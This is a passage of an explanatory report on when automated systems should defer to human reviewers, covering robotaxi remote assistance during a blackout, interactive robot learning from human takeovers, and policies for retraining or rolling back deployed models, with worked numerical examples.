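Here r is the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods for which the post matters, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A longer queue therefore raises the expected harm needed to send a post to reviewers. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ the longest lifetime. With four types and lifetimes of 10,000 periods, β is 0.005. A post with an r of 0.4 then goes to reviewers if 20 or fewer posts of its type are waiting, and a post with an r of 0.04 only if two or fewer are. To choose the next post for review, BACID picks the type with the largest product of queue length and reviewing speed, then takes the oldest post of that type.

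The guarantee limits regret per period relative to an idealised planner whose reviewers answer at once but have limited capacity. BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to √ℓₘₐₓ, while a fixed threshold can have regret proportional to ℓₘₐₓ. If posts mattered for four times as long, BACID's bound would double and the fixed threshold's would quadruple. Lykouris and Weng also prove that, in some settings, no fixed deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth.

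This version assumes that r is known. If the system has to learn r from reviews, an uncertainty bonus like the one in Meta's ranking is not enough. In one example, text posts always form the longer queue, so reviewers never reach a video, and the system leaves every video up even though 95% of them are harmful. The solution is a separate priority queue, limited to one post at a time, for cases whose labels would improve later decisions.

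### Which assumptions the blackout breaks

A surge alone does not invalidate the theorem, which allows both arrivals and staffing to change over time. Other assumptions fit the blackout badly:

- New cases do not depend on earlier answers. A car that gets an answer, however, drives on to the next dark signal and may send another request.
- The harm from waiting adds up post by post. Stopped cars can block one another, so the harm depends on how many there are and where they stand.
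- Within each type, the software's mistakes are independent. In a blackout, one misunderstanding about dark signals could affect every car.
- Reviewers are always right. Senator Markey's office cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

Even if the assumptions held, regret could be low while harm was high. Regret is measured against a planner that also has limited staff and would leave most cases unreviewed in a severe surge. Like MLDemon's loss, it is averaged over the whole period of operation, so one disastrous evening may barely change it.

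Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, compare their system with the best policy that faces the same queue. Their policy defers if the software's chance of being right is below

1 − M/c

where c is the cost of an error and M the full cost of one more referral, including the delays it causes later. If c is 100 and M is 5, the system refers answers that are less than 95% likely to be right. If a backlog raises M to 40, the cut-off falls to 60%. When the queue is full, the system accepts every answer without a check. Their analysis assumes that each case is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of easy and hard ones. A blackout changes that mix for every car at once.

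The order in which cases are handled also matters, because a case can suddenly become more urgent, as when an ambulance comes up behind a stopped car. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be better to delay a case briefly until its urgency becomes clear. In simulations using the view histories of YouTube videos, the paper's scheduling rule saved 11% to 20% of reviewers' time. A scheduler for robotaxis would need data on which cars are blocking emergency vehicles, but Waymo was getting that information through a hotline on which dispatchers were kept on hold. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising problems.

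### Letting the cars decide more

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the context to cross dark signals "more decisively". In the invented fleet, if cars requested confirmation only a fifth as often, requests would fall from 60 a minute to 12, well within the team's capacity.

The drawback is that nobody checks the other 48 crossings. Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to wait at a dark signal, so outsiders cannot judge how useful those checks were.

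The checks also produced labels that engineers could use to improve the software, much as robots learn from human takeovers. Waymo could instead get such labels by auditing a random sample of recorded crossings the next day. This would not create a queue, but it could not stop a bad crossing.

Another remedy is to have fewer cars on the road. In the example, 150 cars would send 15 requests a minute, so parking the other 450 early would keep waits short without removing any checks. Zoox, a competitor, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, but the alert would have to lead to action quickly, because in the example more than 250 cars are standing still after ten minutes. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after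 requests surged.

Both of Waymo's changes apply only to dark traffic signals. After an earthquake, cars might instead send requests about rubble, closed roads or police directions, so a limit based on the total length of the request queue would cover more kinds of emergency.

### Freeway closures and recalls in 2026

In most of Waymo's later problems in 2026, by contrast, cars drove on when they should have stopped. In April and May its robotaxis entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company paused freeway trips and recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software. According to the recall notice, the software might fail to recognise a construction zone or might prioritise avoiding other hazards. Adding more agents would not solve this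 problem, because a car does not request help with a construction zone it has not recognised.

Freeway trips gradually resumed from late July, but the fix did not work well enough. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" on 11 November and banned it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

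*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on one day at the end of November. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) traces the second recall to a crash in May, when a car stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and moved forward into another vehicle. Officers also direct traffic by hand when signals fail, so this fault matters for cars that cross junctions with dark signals without requesting remote assistance.

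Waymo cites its crash record, which by its own count shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. That record covers only collisions, so it does not include cars that stand still in front of an ambulance. To measure that kind of harm, regulators would need the data San Francisco has requested on stops.

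## Robots that ask for human help and learn from it

A remote agent's answer to a Waymo car's request for help gets that one car moving. Robotics researchers also use such help as training data, so that the robot needs less of it later. Each label is the right action for a situation, and a person often supplies it by taking over the controls.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

The simplest way to train a robot is behaviour cloning, in which people demonstrate a task and a model learns to predict what they did in each situation. Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one. After a small error, the robot is in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, so its next prediction is less reliable and the errors build up.

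Suppose that at each step a robot has a 1% chance of straying from the situations its training covered. On a 100-step task, it spends an average of about one step off course if it can return immediately, and 37 if it cannot return. On a 200-step task, the averages are about 2 and 114.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects labels for the situations the robot itself reaches. The robot acts, an expert gives the right action for those situations, and the model retrains on all the labels so far. In early tests, models trained with DAgger learned to steer a car in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros. According to a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), the theory behind DAgger does not guarantee good performance from a limited amount of data.

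In the original version of DAgger, the robot need not carry out the expert's suggestions, so the expert gets little feedback on them. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets a person take the controls whenever the robot seems to be in trouble. But someone has to watch the robot constantly, which is impractical with a large fleet.

### ThriftyDAgger: requests within a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot itself request takeovers, at a rate its supervisor sets. The robot calculates two scores at every step.

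The first is novelty. Several models learn from different random samples of the human data, and each outputs an action, such as a movement along three axes. Novelty is the variance of these actions across the models, averaged over the components of the action. It tends to be low in familiar situations and higher elsewhere.

The second score is risk, which is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of success under the robot's current policy. Q's training target is 1 when the robot reaches the goal, and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next situation, where γ is slightly below 1. Risk therefore also rises with the number of steps left to the goal. If γ is 0.99 and the robot is certain to finish in 50 steps, Q is about 0.6 and the risk is about 0.4.

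The robot requests a takeover if either its novelty score or its risk score is too high. If it used only novelty, it would not ask for help at a narrow gap that it has met often but still gets stuck in. The risk score depends on Q, so using only that score would mean relying on Q in places where there is no data.

The supervisor sets only the target rate of requests for help. If that rate is 1%, each threshold is the level that 1% of the robot's past scores exceeded. The robot regains control when its risk score is below the median of its past risk scores and its proposed action is close enough to the person's.

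Suppose a robot is threading a ring over a cylinder, with invented thresholds of 0.05 for novelty and 0.70 for risk. Control returns to the robot only when the risk is below 0.35 and the squared difference between the two actions is below 0.02. At one point the ring is wedged against the cylinder. Five models output sideways moves of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 cm, so novelty is only 0.004. But Q is 0.22, so the risk is 0.78 and the robot requests help.

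| Situation | Novelty | Difference from person's action | Risk | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring moving freely | 0.004 | – | 0.45 | Robot |
| Ring wedged | 0.004 | – | 0.78 | Person |
| Ring pulled clear | – | 0.01 | 0.50 | Person |
| Ring above the cylinder | – | 0.01 | 0.30 | Robot |

The risk threshold for starting a takeover is higher than the threshold for ending one, which prevents control from switching back and forth every few steps. A risk of 0.50 falls between the two, so whoever has control keeps it.

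### What the budget limits

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on this ring task in simulation, starting from 30 demonstrations. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either the novelty score or the risk score reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

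ThriftyDAgger had some advantage in the simulated comparison because it collected more labels. In successful training runs, people performed an average of 44 actions per run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, they controlled the robot for about 42% of the steps despite a 1% target, because the target limits how often the robot requests help, not how long each takeover lasts. The target also applies separately to the novelty and risk scores, which triggered requests at rates of 1.15% and 0.79%, or about 1.9% together.

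ThriftyDAgger was more clearly useful when people had other work to do. Ten volunteers supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the volunteers found 33 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with the next best method that requests help automatically.

### Fleet-DAgger: many robots, few supervisors

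When there are many robots, several may need help at once. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) give each robot a priority score and send available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. In their preferred version, robots that can no longer move come first, then those whose models are uncertain, then those likely to get stuck. Early in training, the system ignores stuck robots so that supervisors can spend their time teaching.

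They measure success by return on human effort:

ROHE = (M/N) · total reward / (1 + human time)

M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. If ten people help 100 robots for a total of 40,000 steps and the robots complete 2,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 401, or about 0.50. If the robots completed 1,600 tasks but needed half as much help, the return would rise to 0.80. A fleet that completed ten tasks with no help at all would score 1.0, so an operator should look at total output as well.

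In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the preferred version completed the most tasks and achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors in those simulations were trained software, however, and the advantage was small when two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so disagreement among the models did not necessarily mean that a robot needed help. The study also assumed that supervisors switch between robots instantly and that robots run into trouble independently, unlike Waymo's cars in the power cut.

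### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Takeovers provide labels only while a person is in control. Reinforcement learning can also use the rest of the robot's experience, including its failures. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined the two for a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP:

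1. The robot starts from demonstrations and attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and experts take over in some attempts to correct mistakes.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number.
3. Software compares these predictions before and after each stretch of actions. If 300 steps remained and 220 remain 50 steps later, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If 290 remain, it is 40 behind.
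4. The robot's model retrains on all the attempts, with a tag that marks each action as positive or negative. When the robot works, engineers set the tag to positive, so the model produces the kind of action that went well.

The training on real robots more than doubled the number of espressos made and varied laundry items completed per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

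The amount of human input varied by task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers increased output per hour by 50%. For box assembly, two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers, doubled output. Amin and colleagues explain that takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes but disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality and cannot easily teach it to work faster. Even without takeovers, people had to judge the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts.

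*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to a fleet of 16 robots, training one model on eight tasks with about 60 robot-hours of new experience and occasional human takeovers. The model's average score was 0.95 across all tasks and 0.91 on four long ones, such as making tea, where RECAP scored 0.77 and HG-DAgger 0.73. These scores are averages over the steps of a task, with half marks for a step that needed a retry, so they can be higher than the share of tasks completed. For example, a robot with an independent 91% chance of completing each of six steps would finish the whole task only 57% of the time.

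*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that needs no human takeovers after its initial training. When one of its 96 robots fails, software takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the end of the attempt and finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot. The shared model then trains more often on what those robots did next. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on robots that had not collected training data. The method may not help with a problem that no robot has yet overcome, because it relies on successful examples.

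It also still needs people to label outcomes and reset the scenes. Each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so the fleet required around 1,440 labels an hour.

### When the judge of success stops working

One way to save that labour is to train an image classifier to recognise success. But if the classifier's output is used as the reward to train the robot, a false success ends the attempt and rewards whatever the robot was doing.

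Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, tested how well such a judge works after the scene changes. They compared its verdicts with human confirmations of success, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. After two changes of scene, a fixed judge scored about 46% for a robot that pushed sweets and about 40% for one that put away medicine boxes. The scores of a judge that kept learning fell after each change but recovered, finishing at about 96% and 91% on the same tasks.

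The updating rule counts an image as a positive example only if a human has confirmed the success. Every other image counts as a provisional failure, even if the judge classified it as a success. This prevents the judge from being trained on its own false successes as if they were real. A new version of the judge must score at least 92% on held-out images before the system gradually blends it in.

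This rule wrongly treats a success that nobody confirms as an example of failure. The agreement scores use the same labels, so they cannot reveal this error. The robots' success rates are better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts with the sweets and 73% with the medicine boxes, compared with 70% and 47% without the updated judge.

Across six tasks, each starting from 20 or 30 demonstrations, EvoHIL succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts under that lighting. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also combines reinforcement learning with takeovers, succeeded in 13% to 50%. The judge accounts for only part of this difference, because EvoHIL, unlike HIL-SERL, also trained on old recordings that software had altered to show different lighting.

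### Failures that trigger no request

ThriftyDAgger learns its risk score from past attempts, so it may miss a new kind of failure. Suppose a supplier changes the glue on the labels that a robot sticks on boxes. The labels look the same but fall off an hour later. As with the recalled phone charger, nothing in the inputs has changed, so the robot doesn't ask for help. A camera that checks the finished box would also record a success.

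Other detectors have related gaps. *SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on labelled successes and failures, and therefore tests it separately on tasks absent from the training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It checks for both unfamiliar internal signals and contradictory planned movements, because unfamiliar scenes can be harmless and some failures look normal on camera. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for erratic movement and lack of progress, and notes that these two categories may not cover every failure. Neither category would cover the glue problem, though a random audit of boxes the next day could still reveal it.

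### Late takeovers teach late corrections

A supervisor may take over late because they are distracted or are waiting to see whether the robot recovers by itself. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested the effect of such delays on a simulated walking robot. With equal amounts of expert data, robots that learned from late takeovers had about three times as many runs end early as those that learned from prompt ones.

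One remedy is to treat a robot's actions just before a human takes over as mistakes. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such methods allow for the driver's reaction time. If reaction times vary, a fixed allowance may label good actions as mistakes or miss the original mistake.

Zhu and colleagues instead had supervisors grade each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had happened or that they could not prevent. The software learns which actions to avoid by comparing driving that led to takeovers with driving that did not, taking the grades into account. On a simulated motorway, 34% of the method's runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The rate was 58% when rough preset grades replaced the supervisors' grades, so the method depends on supervisors reporting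 accurately how late they took over.

### Fewer takeovers can mean less attention

Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to become less attentive as a robot improves. Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in 200 of its first 1,000 runs, and its supervisor catches 180 of them. Some months later it makes 180 in 1,000 runs, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches only 90. Takeovers have halved, but mistakes have fallen by only a tenth, and uncaught mistakes have risen from 20 to 90.

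The rate of automatic requests can also be a misleading measure of learning. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from the robot's own past scores to meet a target rate, so the number of requests mainly reflects that target. If an operator lowers the target from 1% to 0.5%, requests will fall even if the robot has learned nothing.

The choice of measure matters too, because a run with fewer takeovers can spend more time under human control. *I3L* (2026) tracks both the number of takeovers and the share of time under human control. In a run of 1,000 video frames, one takeover of 400 frames gives a count of 1 and a share of 40%, while eight takeovers of 20 frames each give a count of 8 and a share of 16%.

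Neither measure includes mistakes that nobody caught. To find those, someone other than the supervisor has to check a random sample of the runs without a takeover. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about two serious mistakes at first and about ten later.

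## Retraining and rollback: learned policies for repairing a model

Human corrections improve a deployed model only if somebody decides to train on them. At any time, the model's owner can keep it, fine-tune it (train it a little further on recent cases), retrain it on fresh data, or roll back to an older version. Keeping the model takes no work now but may lead to more mistakes later. Retraining takes labels, computing and testing, and the new version may be worse. A rollback is quick, but an older model may not fit current conditions.

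### Retraining at every alarm

Suppose the marketplace's model makes 100 mistakes a day when it is new. Every ten days sellers' habits change slightly, which sets off a drift alarm and raises the daily number of mistakes by ten. Retraining brings the number back to 100 but costs as much as 500 mistakes. Over 60 days, alarms go off on days 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51.

| Policy | Extra mistakes | Cost of retraining, in mistakes | Total |
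|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain at every alarm | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Never retrain | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Retrain on days 21 and 41 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Retrain once, on day 31 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

All five alarms are correct, but retraining after each one costs more than doing nothing. Delaying a repair until the next alarm adds only 100 mistakes and saves 500.

The answer changes when the fault is larger. The recalled phone charger added 200 mistakes a day, so a successful retraining would break even in two and a half days.

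### Forecasting whether a new model will pay

The owner in this example knows how quickly accuracy will fall. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study the more usual case in which the owner has to forecast it. They divide time into periods and try to minimise

α · (number of retrainings) + (sum of the model's error rates over all periods)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. The marketplace handles 100,000 listings in ten days, so its α is 500/100,000, or 0.005.

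They also prove that the best schedule never contains more than T − √(α/L) retrainings. T is the number of periods, and L is the largest possible difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart. With six periods and an L of 0.001, the limit for the marketplace is 3.8. Its owner could therefore tell, before making any forecast, that retraining at all five alarms would be too often. The best number of retrainings is one, which is well below the limit.

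To choose the dates, they propose a method called the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF):

1. It collects the error rates of earlier versions of the model, both on data from the time of their training and on later data.
2. A linear regression predicts future error rates from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and the latest shift in the average inputs. This also gives a forecast for models that nobody has trained yet.
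3. The method turns each prediction into a range of possible values with probabilities.
4. It adds up the possible costs until the end of the schedule, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model.
5. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

The last step guards against a poor forecast. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 1.20 and a 95th percentile of 1.40, while retraining has a median of 1.15 and a 95th percentile of 1.50. The method keeps the model, because retraining lowers the median cost by only 0.05 but raises the 95th percentile by 0.10.

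Deciding when to retrain is a small reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the date and the model in use, the actions are to keep or retrain that model, and each action determines which model is used next. The only unknown is how accurate the models will be. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from past records without trying out actions. Most such algorithms need far more records than a company has, because it may have trained only 10 or 20 versions of a model. Regol and colleagues tried least-squares policy iteration, which suits small datasets, but it did worse than every drift detector on four of the six datasets they tested. UPF needs less data because it learns only the error rates and calculates the rest.

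### Forecasts against drift alarms

The researchers compared UPF with retraining triggered by drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier method that also considers costs. The table shows average results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. ADWIN is a drift detector, and the percentage is its significance level, so the 50% version raises alarms more readily.

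| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| ADWIN, 50% | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule, known only afterwards | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The detectors retrained equally often at both retraining costs because they cannot take the cost into account. UPF almost stopped retraining when the cost was high, and even when the cost was low, it retrained less than half as often as the best schedule did.

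Small differences in the table may not mean much. At the higher price, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so both kept the same starting model and should have had the same cost. The reported costs differ by 0.10, which is more than UPF's advantage over CARA.

Over the full range of prices, UPF had lower costs than every rival on six of seven datasets. Compared with those of the best rival on each dataset, its costs were 18% lower on wildlife photographs, 8% lower on a simulated concept drift, 5% lower on electricity prices and less than 1% lower on the other three. CARA did slightly better than UPF on the seventh dataset, flight delays.

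UPF therefore helps most where accuracy changes in a regular way. On a dataset of game reviews with less regular trends, it retrained about the right number of times when retraining was cheap, but at the wrong moments. In the main tests, UPF also had a history of models from earlier periods. The owner of a new system would not have this history, although Regol and colleagues report good results with a shorter one.

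### DARE: a bandit with two actions

V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, use a bandit that learns from the results of its own decisions, whereas UPF works from forecasts. Their system, DARE (Drift-Aware Retraining Engine), replays past data in batches and can only defer or fine-tune after each one.

It chooses between them with LinUCB, a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule that takes the current situation into account. The rule picks the action a with the highest value of

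θₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The list x describes the current situation, including measures of drift and recent performance. The weights θₐ, learned from past results, turn that list into a predicted reward for the action. The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the system has tried the action, so the square root is large when the system has rarely tried it in situations like the current one. Here α sets the amount of exploration, not the price of retraining, and V and Ji fix it at 0.25.

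If the only drift measure is always 1, then in the standard version A is 1 plus the number of times the system has tried the action. After 99 deferrals and 3 fine-tunings, the bonus is 0.25/√100 = 0.025 for deferring and 0.25/√4 = 0.125 for fine-tuning. With predicted rewards of 0.05 for deferring and 0.02 for fine-tuning, the totals are 0.075 and 0.145, so the system fine-tunes. If it had fine-tuned 24 times instead of 3, with the same predicted rewards, the total for fine-tuning would be 0.07 and the system would defer.

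The system calculates the reward after the labels arrive:

reward = change in performance − weighted running time − penalty for updating + bonus for deferring when drift is low

The penalty and the bonus both discourage frequent updates. Like ADAPT's bandit in customs, LinUCB does not plan ahead, so an update gets credit only for improvement in the rolling measure of performance.

### Flight delays and electricity prices

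V and Ji tested DARE mainly on 120,000 flights, in batches of 200. The model had to predict which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late, as about 17.5% did. Every policy used the same model and fine-tuning step, so they differed only in when they updated the model. The drift-threshold policy updated it when a drift score stayed above 1.8 for three batches in a row.

| Policy | Batches followed by an update | Total update time | Late flights flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
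|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 batches | 9.9% | 2.29 s | 48% | 0.172 | 50.9% |
| Drift threshold | 11.5% | 1.85 s | 45% | 0.155 | 50.0% |
| LinUCB | 1.6% | 0.27 s | 60% | 0.207 | 50.6% |

F1 combines the share of late flights that the model flagged with the share of its flags that were right. LinUCB had the highest F1 and made about nine updates, while the ten-batch schedule made nearly 60. It also beat a schedule of one update every 64 batches, which V and Ji chose to match its update rate, and used 31% less running time.

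However, the model hardly worked under any policy. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on late and punctual flights, and guessing scores 50%. V and Ji acknowledge the poor performance but argue that the policies can still be compared because they share a model. But F1 also rises when a model simply flags more flights as late. Tossing a coin for each flight would give an F1 of about 0.26, and flagging every flight about 0.30, both higher than any F1 in the table. The reported rates imply that the model flagged about 59% of all flights under LinUCB and 47% under the ten-batch schedule, which could explain much of the difference in F1.

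The comparison with never retraining is also uninformative. That policy scored zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy, which would mean the model was wrong about every flight. The most likely explanation is that the model had not been trained before the test began.

Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the policy. When V and Ji rewarded improvements in accuracy instead of F1, the number of updates rose from about 8 to 169. When they delayed the labels by up to ten batches, DARE hardly changed its behaviour, and its F1 rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.223. This shows stability, but it may also mean that the policy was not learning much from the labels.

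For a second dataset, on electricity prices, they report only that LinUCB updated much less often than the simple rules. The drift threshold chosen for flights did not work reliably on this dataset without retuning. The results therefore support the claim that DARE saves updates, but not that it keeps a useful model accurate.

### Choosing among old and new versions

Neither UPF nor DARE includes the option of returning to an older model, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a chatbot update in April 2025. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, tested bandits that have this option. The researchers divided each of two datasets into eight consecutive parts and trained a new model after each part. For every batch of new cases, the bandits could choose any model trained so far, so switching to an earlier one amounted to an automatic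 rollback.

One dataset contained census records, and the task was to predict who earned over $50,000. The other contained bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. For the fraud data, the researchers deliberately made the later models overfit, so that they did well on past cases and badly on new ones.

| Strategy | Census, balanced accuracy | Fraud, precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
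| Always use the newest | 59.2% | 0.052 |
| Switch if the validation score is better | 60.0% | 0.065 |
| Switch if an A/B test favours the new model | 65.7% | 0.055 |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 64.2% | 0.069 |
| Upper-confidence-bound bandit | 64.0% | 0.053 |
| Thompson sampling | 61.2% | 0.055 |

Always using the newest version did worst on both datasets, which is a good reason to keep old ones available. The evidence for using bandits is weaker. A/B testing, which compares the current model with its replacement on new data, did best on the census records. On the fraud data, the epsilon-greedy bandit found the best early model and stayed with it, while the upper-confidence-bound bandit switched to each new version in turn, so it did little better than always using the newest. The exploration settings also differed between the datasets, and an owner would have to choose them before seeing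 the results.

The bandits learned from a poor reward. McClendon and colleagues gave a model 1 point if its performance was higher than on the previous batch and 0 otherwise. A model whose accuracy varies slightly and randomly around 90% therefore earns a point about half the time, and so does one whose accuracy varies around 60%. Rewarding the level of performance would give the more accurate model a higher reward.

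In many applications, a company also doesn't need to explore on live cases, because it can run five versions of a model on the same case, use the answer of only one, and score all five when the label arrives. Customs inspection is different because officers can open only a limited number of containers. Bandits become useful when running several versions is too expensive, or when only some decisions produce a label, as in bank lending, where the bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

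### Self-healing: diagnosis before repair

All these policies choose a repair without finding out what went wrong. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the harm this can do. A faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless. Accuracy appears to collapse, the system retrains on the bad batch, and the new model is worse than the one it replaced.

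They propose a system with four stages, and built a version called H-LLM around a language model:

1. Monitoring: a drift detector raises an alarm.
2. Diagnosis: the language model reads summary statistics from before and after the change, and proposes causes with a confidence score for each.
3. Adaptation: it proposes repairs that fit those causes, such as removing impossible values and retraining on the rest.
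4. Testing: software tries each repair on recent data and adopts the best one only if it beats doing nothing.

In one example, the lowest insulin reading in a new batch was negative. The language model diagnosed data-entry errors with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

The main test used simulated diabetes records. The researchers changed the link between patients' features and the disease while also corrupting some of the data. With 5% of the values corrupted in two columns, H-LLM reached 93% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best standard method and 44% without retraining. With eight corrupted columns, the figures were 68%, 54% and 45%.

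The final test also makes false alarms less harmful, because a repair that doesn't improve the results never takes effect. H-LLM outperformed the standard methods on each of five public datasets with corrupted inputs, by 2 to 23 percentage points.

However, these tests favour H-LLM. In the public datasets, the researchers corrupted the inputs by multiplying some features by a fixed factor, which shows up clearly in summary statistics and is easy to reverse. The standard methods had no step for cleaning data, so the results don't show how much a language model adds to an ordinary check for impossible values. H-LLM also diagnosed problems better when the corruption was more obvious. It would find nothing unusual in the statistics of the recalled charger's listings, although it might work out the cause if somebody gave it the recall notice.

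Rauba and colleagues list accurate diagnosis and the choice of repair as unsolved problems in complex settings. Testing a repair is also difficult because it requires trustworthy labelled data from after the change. If a faulty sensor is still corrupting the labels, a repair that reproduces the sensor's errors may score well on the test.

### Late labels and hidden faults

A reward based on accuracy needs labels from before and after the repair. A lender that waits a year to see who defaults would make 12 monthly retraining decisions before seeing the full result of the first. The longest delay in DARE was ten batches, or only 2,000 flights.

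Even when labels arrive quickly, the reward is noisy. MLDemon's estimates of accuracy from a few labels are imprecise, and a reward depends on the difference between two such estimates. Suppose retraining cuts the marketplace's error rate from 3% to 1%, and reviewers check 100 random listings the day before and another 100 the day after. The chance that they find at least as many mistakes afterwards is about 22%, and in that case a policy trained on those two days would receive no positive reward for a very good repair. If the reviewers checked only suspicious listings, the comparison could also be biased, because a new model changes which listings look suspicious.

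A successful repair can also hide the fault that led to it. Suppose another team's software starts sending the marketplace every price in cents instead of dollars. The drift alarm goes off, the model retrains on prices in cents, and accuracy recovers. In their experiments, Regol and colleagues reset the drift detectors after each retraining, using the latest training data as the new baseline. A marketplace detector reset this way would treat cents as normal. Nobody would then have a reason to look for the faulty software, which might also be sending wrong prices to other systems. When somebody did fix it, the model would fail again because it had been retrained on prices in cents.

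Rollback can hide a fault in a similar way. If a mistake in preparing the training data spoils a new version, returning to the old one restores accuracy, but the next retraining will repeat the mistake. To prevent this, an owner could keep the data that triggered each alarm and require a person to record a cause before closing the case, even if the repair has worked.

### Retraining on the model's own labels

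When human labels are scarce, companies sometimes have a model label the data for its own retraining. The new model can then learn the old one's mistakes. In the case of the recalled charger, the old model labels every charger listing "publish", which adds 200 wrong examples a day to the new model's training data.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) shows that a further problem arises when people adapt to the model. In the paper's main example, a college retrains its admissions model every year. Applicants know how last year's model made decisions and improve their applications accordingly. The improvements are real, so applicants become more likely to be qualified. The college then adds these applicants to its training data, using the model's decisions as labels, and also adds a few cases labelled by people.

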